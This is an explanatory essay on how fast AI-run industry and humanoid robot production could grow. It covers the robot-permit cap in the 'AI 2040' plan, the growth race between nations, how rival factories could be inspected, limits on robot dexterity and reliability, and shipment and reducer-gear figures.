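*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, describes a plan in which countries confine AI-run industry to special economic zones and monitor it there. Their production of robots and computing power can grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032, the United States has a cap of 80 million robots, and companies trade permits that cost about $200,000 each. The zones would make cheating easier to spot, because any automated factory outside them would break the rules, however many robots it had.

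The cap still allows rapid growth. Fourfold a year means doubling every six months, the same pace as the recent trend in humanoid production. American output in the scenario grows by a little over 80% a year from 2033 to 2039, a continuous rate of about 0.59. That happens to equal Binder's maximum after construction lags, though he assumes 2017 technology and counts only physical output. The cap therefore slows industry only compared with the faster growth that the AI Futures Project expects without it. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* adds that only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, even with this slowdown.

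The LessWrong reviewer expects permits to cost more than $200,000, and Binder's figures support this. With a $200,000 permit, a $30,000 robot that replaces $280,000 of wages a year would pay for itself and the permit in about ten months. Robot labour would become less valuable as robots multiplied, but early buyers would have good reason to bid more than $200,000.

Selling 80 million permits at $200,000 each would raise $16 trillion, or about $47,000 for every American. The scenario includes a citizens' dividend of $45,000 in the same year. Payments of that size could make a cap popular, but they would also tempt politicians to raise the cap, since selling more permits would bring in more money.

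The reviewer thinks the robot cap would be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. An equal limit per person would reduce China's lead but still allow it about four times as many robots as the United States, because its population is larger. A limit based on existing numbers would favour China even more. Governments would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. If a self-driving excavator and a small humanoid each needed one permit, companies would build more excavators. The reviewer suggests leaving robots out of the main agreement and negotiating the cap a year or two later.

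A reader of *AI 2040* thought the American government would be more likely to take over the AI companies, perhaps under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president wide powers over private industry. Nationalisation would end the race between American companies, but not the race with China. It would also give a few officials a great deal of power.

### If a rival refuses

Binder thinks a government that restrained automated industry would lose out to one that didn't. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build in a neighboring state. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even an agreement between the two would fail unless they could stop every other country, because the temptation to build would last, and he expects some country to give in.

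In Binder's simple example of an automated economy, the maximum growth rate is about 0.8. Suppose two countries start with equal industries. One reinvests everything and grows at 0.8, while the other reinvests half and grows at 0.4. After two years the first has grown 4.95-fold and the second 2.23-fold, so the first is about 2.2 times as large. The general formula for the ratio after t years is e<sup>gt/2</sup>, where g is the maximum growth rate. (Binder's own example, in which a country gets four times ahead, is a two-year head start when output doubles every year.)

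| Maximum growth rate | Lead after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (Binder's simple example) | 2.2 times | 7.4 times | 55 times |
| 0.59 (with construction lags) | 1.8 times | 4.4 times | 19 times |
| 0.38 (solar power and lags) | 1.5 times | 2.6 times | 6.7 times |
| 0.1 (a much slower build-out) | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |

So Binder's objection is strong if industry can grow as fast as he thinks, but much weaker if Lee is right. The lead shown in the table is also too large, because no country can reinvest all its output while its people need food and homes. With a maximum growth rate of 0.8, if the faster country reinvested 80% of its output, it would be 1.6 times as large as the other after two years.

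Some rules would slow growth less than giving up half of reinvestment. Suppose a country required stop controls, sensors and records that made all its plant and machinery 10% more expensive. If 8% of its capital wore out each year, its growth rate would fall from 0.8 to about 0.72. Its capital stock would be 15% smaller than its rival's after two years and less than half the size after ten. A government could probably accept the first gap, but might not accept the second unless its rivals adopted similar rules.

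In a podcast interview for Forethought, Binder argued that industry could double roughly every year even under heavy regulation, and that competition makes restraint unstable. But if heavy regulation barely slows growth, a country can keep it without falling far behind. Competition would then push countries to drop limits on the amount of industry much more than rules that make each plant easy to inspect and stop.

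A large group of countries could also grow more slowly than one outsider and still keep its lead for years. Suppose the group has 80% of the world's automated industry and reinvests half its output, while an outsider with 5% reinvests everything. If the maximum continuous growth rate is 0.8 a year, the outsider would need almost seven years to catch up. That would give the group time to bargain with the outsider or stop selling it chips, although each member would be tempted to leave and grow faster.

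### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Being 2.2 times as large as a rival is not enough to dominate the world. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether the leading country in AI could pull much further ahead through growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. Countries that grow at the same exponential rate keep their relative sizes, but if growth keeps speeding up, the leader can get further ahead and might eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output.

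Suppose a country's industry doubles every year at first and its growth rate doubles after every third doubling. If the country starts one year before an otherwise identical rival, its industry will be twice as large as the rival's when the rival begins, 4 times as large four and a half years after its own start, and 11 times as large nine months after that. With steady annual doubling, it would stay twice as large.

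Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it tried hard. The conclusion doesn't account for other countries using force to stop the leader, and it depends on the leader keeping its technology to itself, since rivals that could copy better machines would grow faster too. A commenter in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that secrets would leak less once AI did the research, because no people would know them. He thinks even a small nation with a big enough head start could outgrow everyone else, unless others attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo.

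Those exceptions matter because the leader's rivals would probably have both options. They could see its factories spreading and could act before it produced 99% of the world's output. A country that depended on foreign chips or ore would be especially easy to stop. However, the threat of force would make the race more dangerous even if it kept any one country from winning.

Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, suggests that producing twice as much as a rival could mean a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. This roughly fits history, since an economy growing at 2% a year takes about 35 years to double. But it does not fit an economy that doubles by building more copies of existing factories. Having twice as many of today's drones would be a serious advantage, but it would not amount to a 30-year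 lead in drone technology. Nuclear weapons also let a country deter a much larger opponent, unless the opponent can destroy them or defend against them.

Davidson and MacAskill also discuss whether authoritarian states have a structural advantage in industry, which could let one of them lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial race. An authoritarian government can hold down consumption, which raises reinvestment, and can take land from people who object to a mine. It could also shut down dangerous plants quickly, but its citizens would have little power to make it do so.

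Democracies can redirect their economies too. The United States spent roughly two fifths of its output on the Second World War at the peak. A listener who commented on the podcast raised another doubt about central planning, which is that even if AI learned to calculate the resources needed for a table as well as markets do, it could still struggle to discover how much people want one. This would hinder a planned consumer economy more than an industrial explosion, which would mostly make machines for other machines. Authoritarian governments could therefore have an advantage in the early years, when building quickly matters more than satisfying customers.

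### Checking a rival's factories

If restraint by one country would put it at a disadvantage, governments need agreements that each side can check. The plan in *AI 2040* starts with chips. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones, and put them in data centres that both sides can audit, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The supply of new chips is the easiest part to control because only a few companies can design advanced AI chips and only a few factories can make them. Finding every chip already sold would be harder.

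Robots would be harder to track than chips, because carmakers and many other companies could make many of their parts. But a large automated industry would need mines, power stations and roads. Satellite images can show how many plants a country is building, and electricity records can show whether those plants use more power than their declared purpose requires. Inspectors could not tell from either whether a factory makes tractors or weapons.

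Building a whole parallel industry in secret would also take a long time. Suppose a country secretly builds a network of factories 1% as large as the industry it declares. If the secret network doubles every year and the declared industry every two years, the network needs about 13 years to catch up and must grow 10,000-fold to do so. A government would have a better chance of cheating in its declared factories, for example by making more robots than its quota allowed or preparing civilian plants to make weapons. It could also leave the agreement once it had enough robots.

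American and Soviet inspectors monitored each other's arms factories without learning everything that happened inside. Under a 1987 treaty that banned some of their missiles, Americans lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Inspectors could monitor robot factories this way too, even if nobody fully understood the machines inside. The checks would reveal less, because a missile has an obvious purpose, while a robot can build either houses or drones.

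*AI 2040* also relies on lie detectors that work on both AI systems and people, so that officials could prove they weren't cheating. The LessWrong reviewer gives these about a 70% chance of being ready in time. In the scenario, AI lie detectors become reliable only in 2037, several years after the limits on robots begin. Until then, governments would need inspectors at the sites and the right to visit at short notice.

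### What states have given up before

Governments have sometimes restrained profitable technologies. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to phase out CFCs, ozone-damaging chemicals that companies sold for use in refrigerators and spray cans. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. When emissions of one banned CFC rose unexpectedly in the 2010s, scientists used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. But companies could replace CFCs at modest cost, whereas a country that gives up industrial growth has no substitute for it.

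Agreements about weapons have a worse record when nobody can check them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. The LessWrong reviewer thinks the plan wasn't hopelessly far from working, but the Soviet Union rejected it and tested a bomb three years later. The two countries did not agree to limit their nuclear arsenals until 1972.

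The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is probably a closer precedent for a cap on robots. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships, which were large, expensive and hard to hide. They accepted unequal limits, as the United States and China might have to. The treaty restricted cruisers less, so navies built more of them. Companies could similarly exploit a narrow definition of "robot". Japan resented its smaller share and left the treaty at the end of 1936.

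The limits on battleships lasted about fourteen years, longer than the robot cap in *AI 2040* would need to last. But a battleship took around three years to build, so if one navy cheated, the others had time to respond. If industry doubled every year, a country that took three years to respond could face a rival with eight times as many factories.

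## Can robots do factory work without people?

Most of the five million robots in factories repeat movements that engineers have programmed, such as welding the same seam on one car after another. They do this very well if every part arrives in the same place. People still do much of the work in which the position of parts varies, such as taking a floppy bag out of a pile or feeding a cable through a hole. Cotra thinks robots mainly lack the software for this kind of work, while Lee thinks their hands aren't good enough either.

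If Cotra is right, progress could spread quickly, because a company can send better software to all its robots in a day, whereas it has to build and fit better hands one robot at a time. One way to tell whether a robot needs better software or a better body is to have a skilled person operate it by remote control. If the person can do the job using only the robot's cameras and grippers, the body is good enough and the robot needs better software. If the person fails, better software may not help much.

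### How robots learn a task

Many of the newest robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movement. The model in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) also takes in readings from the robot's joints. It outputs an "action chunk", a short series of motor commands. Suppose a robot has two arms, each with six joints and a gripper, and needs new commands 50 times a second. One second of movement is then a list of 700 numbers. The robot carries out these commands, its cameras take new pictures, and the model calculates the next chunk.

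The model first learns by imitation. A person operates the robot remotely, often by moving a second copy of it by hand, and repeats a 10- to 30-second task hundreds of times. Training adjusts the model until its commands are close to those the person gave in the same situation. Developers also use recordings from other kinds of robot and videos of people at work, according to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026).

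A robot that copies a slow operator will also be slow. Small errors can build up too. Once a gripper drifts off course, its camera shows a scene unlike any in the recordings it learned from, so its next movement is likely to be worse. Developers therefore record people correcting the robot's mistakes, and they let it practise.

Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, describes one method of practice in *π∗0.6* (2025). While the robot repeatedly attempts a task, a second model learns to estimate how much longer the task will take. If the estimate falls from 40 seconds to 30 in only five seconds, the robot has gained five seconds, so its movements in that time were better than usual. Training labels those movements as good and others as bad, and the robot then works with the label set to "good".

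Practice more than doubled the robots' output on espresso-making and the harder laundry task, and roughly halved their failures. One robot made espresso for 13 hours in a row. Assembling cardboard boxes was harder. Output fell after the first round of practice and doubled only after the second.

Robots can also learn from each other's attempts. *Learning from Fleet Experience* describes 96 robots, with those assigned to the same task sharing one model. The model improves using records of which attempts succeeded, without any new demonstrations. If each robot made one attempt a minute, the fleet would make about 138,000 a day, whereas a person recording one demonstration a minute would make 480 in an eight-hour shift.

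This could matter a lot, because the shortage seems to be in data. Coefficient Giving cites an Epoch AI finding that the largest models for handling objects are trained with only about 1% as much computing power as the leading AI models in other fields. More robots at work would produce more recordings, which would improve the models and then increase demand for robots. But that works only if the recordings contain what a robot needs to learn.

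### The missing sense of touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to match people at manual work within decades. Brooks has built robots for decades, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and he expects it to take more than ten years for anyone to profit from a humanoid with even minimal dexterity. His current company sells wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investors' money, but his argument doesn't depend on that.

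Machine learning's earlier successes with speech, images and language relied on carefully prepared data. Speech recognition software, for example, typically cuts sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and splits each frame into frequency bands before learning from it. Engineers had worked out many of these steps for telephone networks, so they already knew which parts of a voice a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back, and a video of a hand doesn't show how hard the fingers are pressing.

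Touch provides a lot of information. The smooth skin of a human hand has about 17,000 pressure receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip, and some nerve endings detect the tiny vibrations an object makes as it starts to slip. In a demonstration at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. With her fingertips numbed, she dropped and fumbled matches and took about four times as long.

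Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, adds that people who operate robots remotely usually can't feel forces at the robot's wrist or do much with its fingers except open and close them. He guesses from videos that the robots are accurate to about 1 to 3 centimetres, which is good enough to fold a towel but far too coarse to plug in a small connector.

The match demonstration is weaker evidence than Brooks suggests. The woman did light the match, so feeling in the fingertips made the job faster but wasn't essential. A robot that worked at a quarter of a person's speed for three times as many hours would still do three quarters as much in a day. But she could still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles, and she had handled small objects all her life. A robot with no force sensing would be worse off than she was.

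Practice may also make up for some of what videos leave out. If a robot crushes boxes by gripping too hard, those attempts fail, and training can steer it towards a gentler grip even without a sense of touch. This works less well when a failure has many possible causes or the damage shows up much later, as it might with a slightly bent connector pin.

If touch turns out to be essential, engineers can add it, though that will take time. Brooks describes a device from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand attached. The robot hand follows the person's fingers, and its sensors record what it touches. He considers this a step forward, but a long way from capturing everything a person feels. If he is right, companies that have collected millions of hours of video will have to start collecting data on touch.

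### Skilled work with simple hands

The most common robot hand is still a gripper with two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s. Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. But some precise work needs only a simple gripper.

In *Refinery* (2025), a robot arm with a two-finger gripper fits together 3D-printed parts, while a second gripper on the table holds one of them. With the same hardware, further training and better planning during the task raised successes on the most difficult assemblies from 12 to 27 out of 30.

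A 90% success rate is still poor for a factory. In the longer assemblies, when a step failed, a person intervened so the robot could continue. If each step worked 90% of the time, the robot would complete five steps without help only 59% of the time.

People who work through machines provide stronger evidence that simple hands are good enough. Surgeons have performed millions of operations with da Vinci robots, whose instruments end in small tools such as jaws or scissors. For more than twenty years the robots gave surgeons almost no sense of force, so surgeons learned to judge it by watching how the tissue moved. Nuclear workers have handled radioactive material with mechanical arms since the 1940s, and engineers used remote-controlled arms to replace parts inside JET, a fusion reactor near Oxford. Both kinds of arm pass some force back to the operator, which supports Brooks's point about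 touch, but they also show how much a person can do without human-like fingers.

All these people used tools chosen for the job, and they often worked more slowly than they would have by hand. Their success suggests that control is the main obstacle where a company can choose the tools and the layout, as it usually can in a factory. Brooks's argument is more persuasive against a general-purpose humanoid meant to do any worker's job without changes to the workplace.

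Companies can also make the job easier for robots. Brooks mentions that packaging has become softer because suction cups pick up soft parcels quickly. Tesla's robots struggled to place fibreglass mats on car batteries, but the company stopped using the mats because tests showed that they made no noticeable difference to noise.

### Failures on the factory floor

Siemens tested a vision-language-action model at its factory in Erlangen, Germany, and described the problems in *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026). The robot had to pick a transparent bag of accessories out of a pile, put it into the space left in a cardboard package, and keep the contents low enough for the package to close. Although the model had already learned other tasks, Siemens needed 2,535 recordings for this one, about ten hours in all. Its engineers repeatedly recorded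 examples, trained the model and tested it, and recorded extra examples of how to recover from particular mistakes.

Ten hours of recordings cost little, but the engineers' time probably costs much more, and a large factory has hundreds of such tasks. The engineering cost will fall quickly if a model that has learned the first fifty tasks can learn the next in an afternoon. If each task needs its own project, robots will spread only as fast as engineers can complete those projects.

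In November 2025, Figure, an American humanoid maker, disclosed results from a longer trial. Its robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, or about one every 50 seconds. The company aimed to place more than 99% of them correctly. At 99%, a robot would misplace about seven parts in a ten-hour shift. The forearm failed more often than any other component of the robots, which supports Lee's worry about durability.

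Newer claims are higher but come with less detail. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* lists 98% reliability in factories for AIR, a Swiss robot, and 99.9% success for the company RoboForce. These are probably the makers' own figures. People can operate AIR remotely, so some of its successes may have involved human help.

The difference between a 98% and a 99.9% success rate has a large effect on how many people a factory needs. Suppose a robot does one task every 30 seconds and an attendant needs five minutes to fix each failure.

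| Success rate | Working time between failures | Most robots one attendant could handle |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 25 minutes | 6 |
| 99% | 50 minutes | 11 |
| 99.9% | 8 hours 20 minutes | 101 |
| 99.99% | 3.5 days | about 1,000 |

In practice an attendant could handle fewer robots, because several would sometimes fail at once. Even so, at 99.9% a factory could cut most of its labour, though it would still need some people. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* reports that the best current models are much less reliable than humans and can do only a small fraction of the tasks a general-purpose robot would need to do. It is also hard to tell when a model is in a situation it has had too little practice with, so attendants can't watch only at the risky moments.

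Productivity claims need similar care. HumanoidMegaHub reports that Aeon, Japan's largest retailer, opened a logistics centre in October with more than 90 robots working at three to four times human productivity, and cut 39 workers. If 90 robots each did the work of three people, they would replace 270 people, so the productivity figure probably covers only certain tasks or hours.

### Who buys humanoids

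Humanoid makers sold far more robots in 2026 than in 2025, though nobody knows exactly how many. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives more than 22,000 for the first half of the year. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) cites a total of about 19,100 from the research firm Smart Analytics Global. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone had shipped over 30,000. The market research firm IDC counted almost 25,000, according to 胡's *机构称中国机器人全球出货量占比超七成，上半年智元出货量超宇树* (2026) in the business news outlet Yicai.

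The firms also disagree about what the robots are for.

| Counted by | Shipments, first half of 2026 | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 | over 60% entertainment, research and data collection; 19% service; 13% manufacturing; 5% logistics |
| IDC | almost 25,000 | 69% research, education, shows and government data-collection centres |
| Smart Analytics Global | about 19,100 | over 70% industrial and commercial |

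Smart Analytics Global's category is presumably much broader than factory work, since a robot rented out to dance at a shopping centre is arguably commercial. Counterpoint's breakdown implies that roughly 4,000 humanoids went into manufacturing and logistics in six months. By comparison, companies made about 570,000 robotic arms in all of 2025.

Humanoid robot shipments rose again in the third quarter of 2026. Counterpoint counted more than 16,000, bringing the nine-month total to over 38,000, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Shops, theme parks and public venues accounted for most of the growth. IDC (2026) forecasts more than 510,000 a year by 2030, which would mean doubling about once a year from the roughly 16,000 made in 2025.

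UBTech, a Chinese company that specialises in factory robots, is preparing for much larger sales. In September it opened a plant in Liuzhou that can make 10,000 humanoids a year and can finish one every ten minutes, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026). At that pace, making 10,000 robots would take about 1,670 hours, or roughly one shift a day for most of a year. If the line could keep up the pace day and night, it would make more than 50,000 a year.

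The plant also uses some of the company's own products. TechRadar's *China’s UBTech opens world-first factory that builds a humanoid robot* describes humanoids unloading materials there, alongside driverless vehicles. Robots are helping to make robots, but unloading is among the simplest jobs in a factory.

UBTech sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026). Revenue from them, including services, was 590 million yuan, or about 640,000 yuan (very roughly $90,000) each. Binder's central estimate for a robot body is $30,000. Counterpoint's figures imply that UBTech shipped about 3,200 humanoids in the third quarter. Some may have been a new model for reception desks, so it isn't clear how many went to factories.

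Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, concludes that mass production of humanoid robots exceeds proven demand, and that makers must next show the robots can work reliably and cheaply enough. Investors seem to have doubts too. Modern Robotics & A.I. cites a report that investment in Chinese humanoid makers fell from 35.4 billion yuan in June to 8.7 billion in October.

There are some signs of industrial demand for humanoid robots. Counterpoint reports that groups of AgiBot humanoids are working on production lines for electronics and car parts, and AgiBot says more than 1,000 of its robots are in Chinese factories. The tractor maker AGCO has agreed to use humanoids at a 79-year-old factory in Kansas from 2027, according to HumanoidMegaHub. A humanoid's advantage over a robot bolted to the floor is clearest in an old building designed for people.

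The rise in sales is still weak evidence against Lee's forecast, because selling robots to greet theme park visitors does little to advance the automation of steelworks. Repeat orders from factories that have already used the robots for a year would be better evidence.

### Factories that run in the dark

A "lights-out" factory runs with nobody inside, so the lights can stay off. FANUC, a Japanese company, has made robots this way near Mount Fuji since 2001, and its machines can run unattended for up to 30 days. Many smaller workshops do something similar overnight. Workers load blocks of metal in the evening, and a machine cuts them one after another until morning.

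This work doesn't need a humanoid or a vision-language-action model, because the parts are rigid and arrive in known positions, and the machines repeat the same operations. A machine usually runs out of metal or wears down a cutting tool long before the work requires any judgement.

A connected production line is much harder to leave unattended than the same machines working separately, because one breakdown can stop them all. If a line has 50 machines, each breaks down once every 1,000 hours on average, and any breakdown stops the line, it will stop about every 20 hours. To average 30 days between stops, each machine would have to run for 36,000 hours, or about four years, between breakdowns. Stores of half-finished parts between the machines can let the rest of the line keep running during a short repair.

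Factories called "lights-out" often run without people only in part of the building or for part of the day. Philips made electric shavers in the Dutch town of Drachten with 128 robots, but nine people still checked the quality. Workers at such sites also deliver materials, change tools, repair machines and prepare them for new products. At a site that changes products every week, this work can cancel out much of the saving from automation.

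People also decide what the factory should make and what to do when something unexpected happens. Zhang (2026), in *Agent Manufacturing*, argues that AI is about to take over much of this coordination, which earlier automation left to engineers and managers. In his example, a customer orders a plastic case for a medical device. One AI system proposes a design and warns that one wall may come out of the mould badly, and a human engineer approves a corrected version. A second system chooses the material and the machining, and a third splits the job between two machines because the best machine is busy.

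The example is partly imaginary. Zhang cites a survey of AI agents in industry, in which 75% of the systems ranged from laboratory tests to prototypes in realistic conditions, and only 9.1% had evidence of real use. General AI models have improved quickly, so the share in use may rise fast. Finding the cause of a fault seems harder to automate than scheduling. Zhang thinks people should keep setting the goals and checking the results however capable AI becomes, because somebody has to be accountable.

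A factory could therefore run without a night shift years before it can run without engineers, or the other way round. AI that can plan production but can't change a worn tool would leave people doing the manual work, as in Forethought's first stage.

### Robots and factories designed by AI

AI has designed working robots, though so far they have mostly been small and simple. In 2000, Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack of Brandeis University let a program evolve crawling robots in simulation. A 3D printer made the bodies, and people snapped in the motors. In 2023, a team including Sam Kriegman of Northwestern University used a program to design a walking robot in 26 seconds on a laptop. They moulded the robot from silicone, and it walked when they pumped air in and out.

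In 2025, MIT researchers used generative AI to reshape some parts of a jumping robot they had designed. The new version jumped 41% higher than the original.

These three designs worked in the real world, but many simulated robots would not. Simulators often model friction and soft materials inaccurately, and a program searching for the best score can exploit those errors. It may find a robot that appears to run very fast only because its feet slide through the simulated floor.

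Companies also use simulation to plan factories. Zhang mentions that PepsiCo designs its factories with Nvidia software, which lets engineers test a layout before anyone moves a machine. AI can compare thousands of layouts this way, but people still have to build the chosen one and find out what the simulation left out.

Today's AI models have far more engineering knowledge than the programs behind the early robots, so those experiments are a poor guide to what AI could design now. Testing may be a longer-lasting obstacle than design. Testing whether a new gear unit will survive 10,000 hours in a robot's elbow takes nearly 14 months under normal conditions. A company can run a hundred units side by side and work them harder than usual to wear them out sooner. But extra strain can cause different failures from ordinary use, and a company that skips the full test may discover that the elbow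 is weak only after making a million of them.

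## How quickly could factories, components and power be built?

If a company had a robot that could do most manual jobs and buyers wanted millions of them, the company would need factories and parts to make them. Denain and Rivière estimate how quickly the world could make these robots. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* looks at the whole American economy, where electricity supply takes longer to expand than robot production.

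### How fast production has grown in wartime

Denain and Rivière begin with wars, when governments suddenly wanted far more of something than factories were making. They compare production's annual growth rate before and after demand jumped.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 |
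| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 (no growth) | 4.65-fold | about 4.7 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 (no growth) | 1.7-fold | 1.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.2 |

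Denain and Rivière treat ratios of 1.4 to 2.2 as the most comparable, which leaves out rubber and drones, and multiply the current growth rates of robot production by them. Production of four-legged robots, for example, already grows about 2.3-fold a year. A wartime jump in demand would raise that to between 3.2-fold and 5.1-fold, so production would double every five to seven months. For robotic arms, drones and wheeled robots, they estimate a doubling time of 10 to 16 months.

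They imagine demand for humanoids jumping at the end of 2027, when factories might be making about 200,000 a year. Applying the wartime ratios gives production of 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. The upper figure is hard to believe, because production would have to grow 5.3-fold a year for three years, and none of the wartime industries grew that fast. Reaching 10 million would take 3.7-fold growth a year, and American production of both tanks and synthetic rubber grew faster than that.

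Robot production could grow faster than this comparison suggests, because a robot that could replace most manual workers would attract far more money than artillery shells do. It could also grow more slowly, because a wartime government can order carmakers to build tanks. Even with that kind of power, the United States needed four years to create a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

### Ten million humanoids a year

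Denain and Rivière then estimate what it would take to make 10 million humanoids a year, about 600 times as many as in 2025. They start from RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot humanoid factory owned by the American company Agility. Agility aims to make 10,000 robots a year there, but Denain and Rivière assume it will make 6,000, or about 0.09 per square foot.

At that density, 10 million robots a year would need about 110 million square feet, or roughly ten square kilometres. Denain and Rivière compare this with 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas, but that plant has roughly 10 million square feet of floor, so about 11 would probably be enough. The estimate depends on a target nobody has reached, as RoboFab now makes only 150 to 500 robots a year. The density still seems plausible, because car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year and a humanoid is smaller than a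 car.

If each of the 20 plants needed 2,000 builders, construction would take 40,000 people. Running the plants would take another 40,000 to 120,000, based on battery and car factories. RoboFab expects to employ 500 people, and with as many workers per square foot, the 20 plants would need nearly 800,000, but Denain and Rivière expect large factories to use labour more efficiently.

Even 800,000 workers is only about 6% of the American manufacturing workforce, so a labor shortage is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Most of the jobs need no advanced skills, and companies could train people while the plants were being built.

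Construction time matters more. Denain and Rivière think a company with unlimited money could open a robot factory in China in six to nine months, rather than the more usual ten to twelve. In most Western countries, they think it would need at least two years. Western companies could save time by converting car factories. Ford took eight to ten months to convert a three-million-square-foot plant in Louisville, Kentucky, to electric vehicles.

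### The shortage of precision gears

Most of a robot's parts are easy to buy in large numbers. Companies make about seven billion cameras a year, so a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. Reducers, the precision gears in a robot's joints, are much scarcer. Denain and Rivière divide the world's yearly production of each type by the number in a fairly simple humanoid:

| Type of reducer | Made each year | Needed per humanoid | Most humanoids per year |
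|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary (thighs and other joints that carry weight) | about 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal (often elbows) | about 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave (wrists and other tight spaces) | about 12 million | 12 | 1,000,000 |

The limit of 500,000 humanoids is about 30 times production in 2025. It assumes that every reducer goes into a humanoid, although makers of robotic arms and other machines need them too. If those buyers kept half the supply, the limit would be 250,000.

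Better hands would use more gears. Tesla's current humanoid has about 50 actuators (motors with their gearing) in each hand, and Denain and Rivière think designs like this could triple the number of reducers per robot. If all the extra reducers were strain wave gears, a humanoid would need 56 of them, and today's production would be enough for only about 210,000 robots. Fingers also need much smaller gears than other joints do, and existing factories may not be able to make such small gears in large numbers. If Lee is right that robots need better hands, the robots will be harder to mass-produce as well as to design.

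Gear production can grow, though, and gear factories don't need clean rooms. Reducers must be accurate to within micrometres, while the most advanced chips must be accurate to within nanometres. Chinese companies are already expanding and accept lower profits than the established Japanese makers. Denain and Rivière expect reducer production to be at least twice today's level by 2028 and four times by 2030. They think production could grow 10- to 30-fold if demand jumped, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

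### Robot production by the end of 2030

If demand jumped at the end of 2027, companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving only about two years of full-speed production before the end of 2030. Denain and Rivière therefore expect fewer humanoids than the wartime comparison suggests. The table gives their estimates of the yearly production rate by the end of 2030.

| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Very difficult |
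|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | over 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Humanoids and quadrupeds both use planetary reducers. Building ten million humanoids a year, with six reducers each, would require 60 million, and building 15 million quadrupeds, with four each, would require another 60 million. The total is 40 times today's production, more than the 30-fold increase that Denain and Rivière consider plausible. The middle column's lower figures, five million humanoids and eight million quadrupeds, would require about 21 times today's production.

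The estimates leave out two things that could speed up production. Denain and Rivière don't include robots that build more robots, and they assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the factories without direction from superintelligent AI.

The first of these would probably make little difference before 2030, because people could do the necessary work, but gears and finished factories would be in short supply. Robots could speed up construction by working at night, but only after companies had made many of them. AI that was much better than people at engineering could help sooner. If it found a way to build a humanoid with half as many planetary and cycloidal reducers, the limit on production would double without any new gear factories.

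### Why the first doubling is slow

Even if companies could make enough robots, they would need machine tools, steel and electricity to put them to work. Binder first looks at this with a simple model. Investors put a share s of the ordinary economy's yearly output into an automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at its maximum growth rate, g. The time until total output has doubled is

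t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gc/s)

where c is the value of capital divided by yearly output. Suppose g is 0.6 and c is 3. If investors put in 13% of output, roughly what the United States now spends on buildings and equipment, total output doubles in 4.5 years. If they put in only 0.1%, it takes 12.5 years. Binder's own figures are about five and about twelve. Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 costs only about eight years, because the automated sector soon grows mainly by reinvesting its own output.

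Today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods but few machine tools and little metal compared with what rapid growth would require. The simple model leaves out this limit and lets investors buy whatever the new sector needs. Binder's fuller model includes it by tracking 71 industries, each of which can produce only as much as its existing plant allows. A computer program chooses how much to invest in each industry so that the economy grows as fast as possible while households consume at least as much as they do now.

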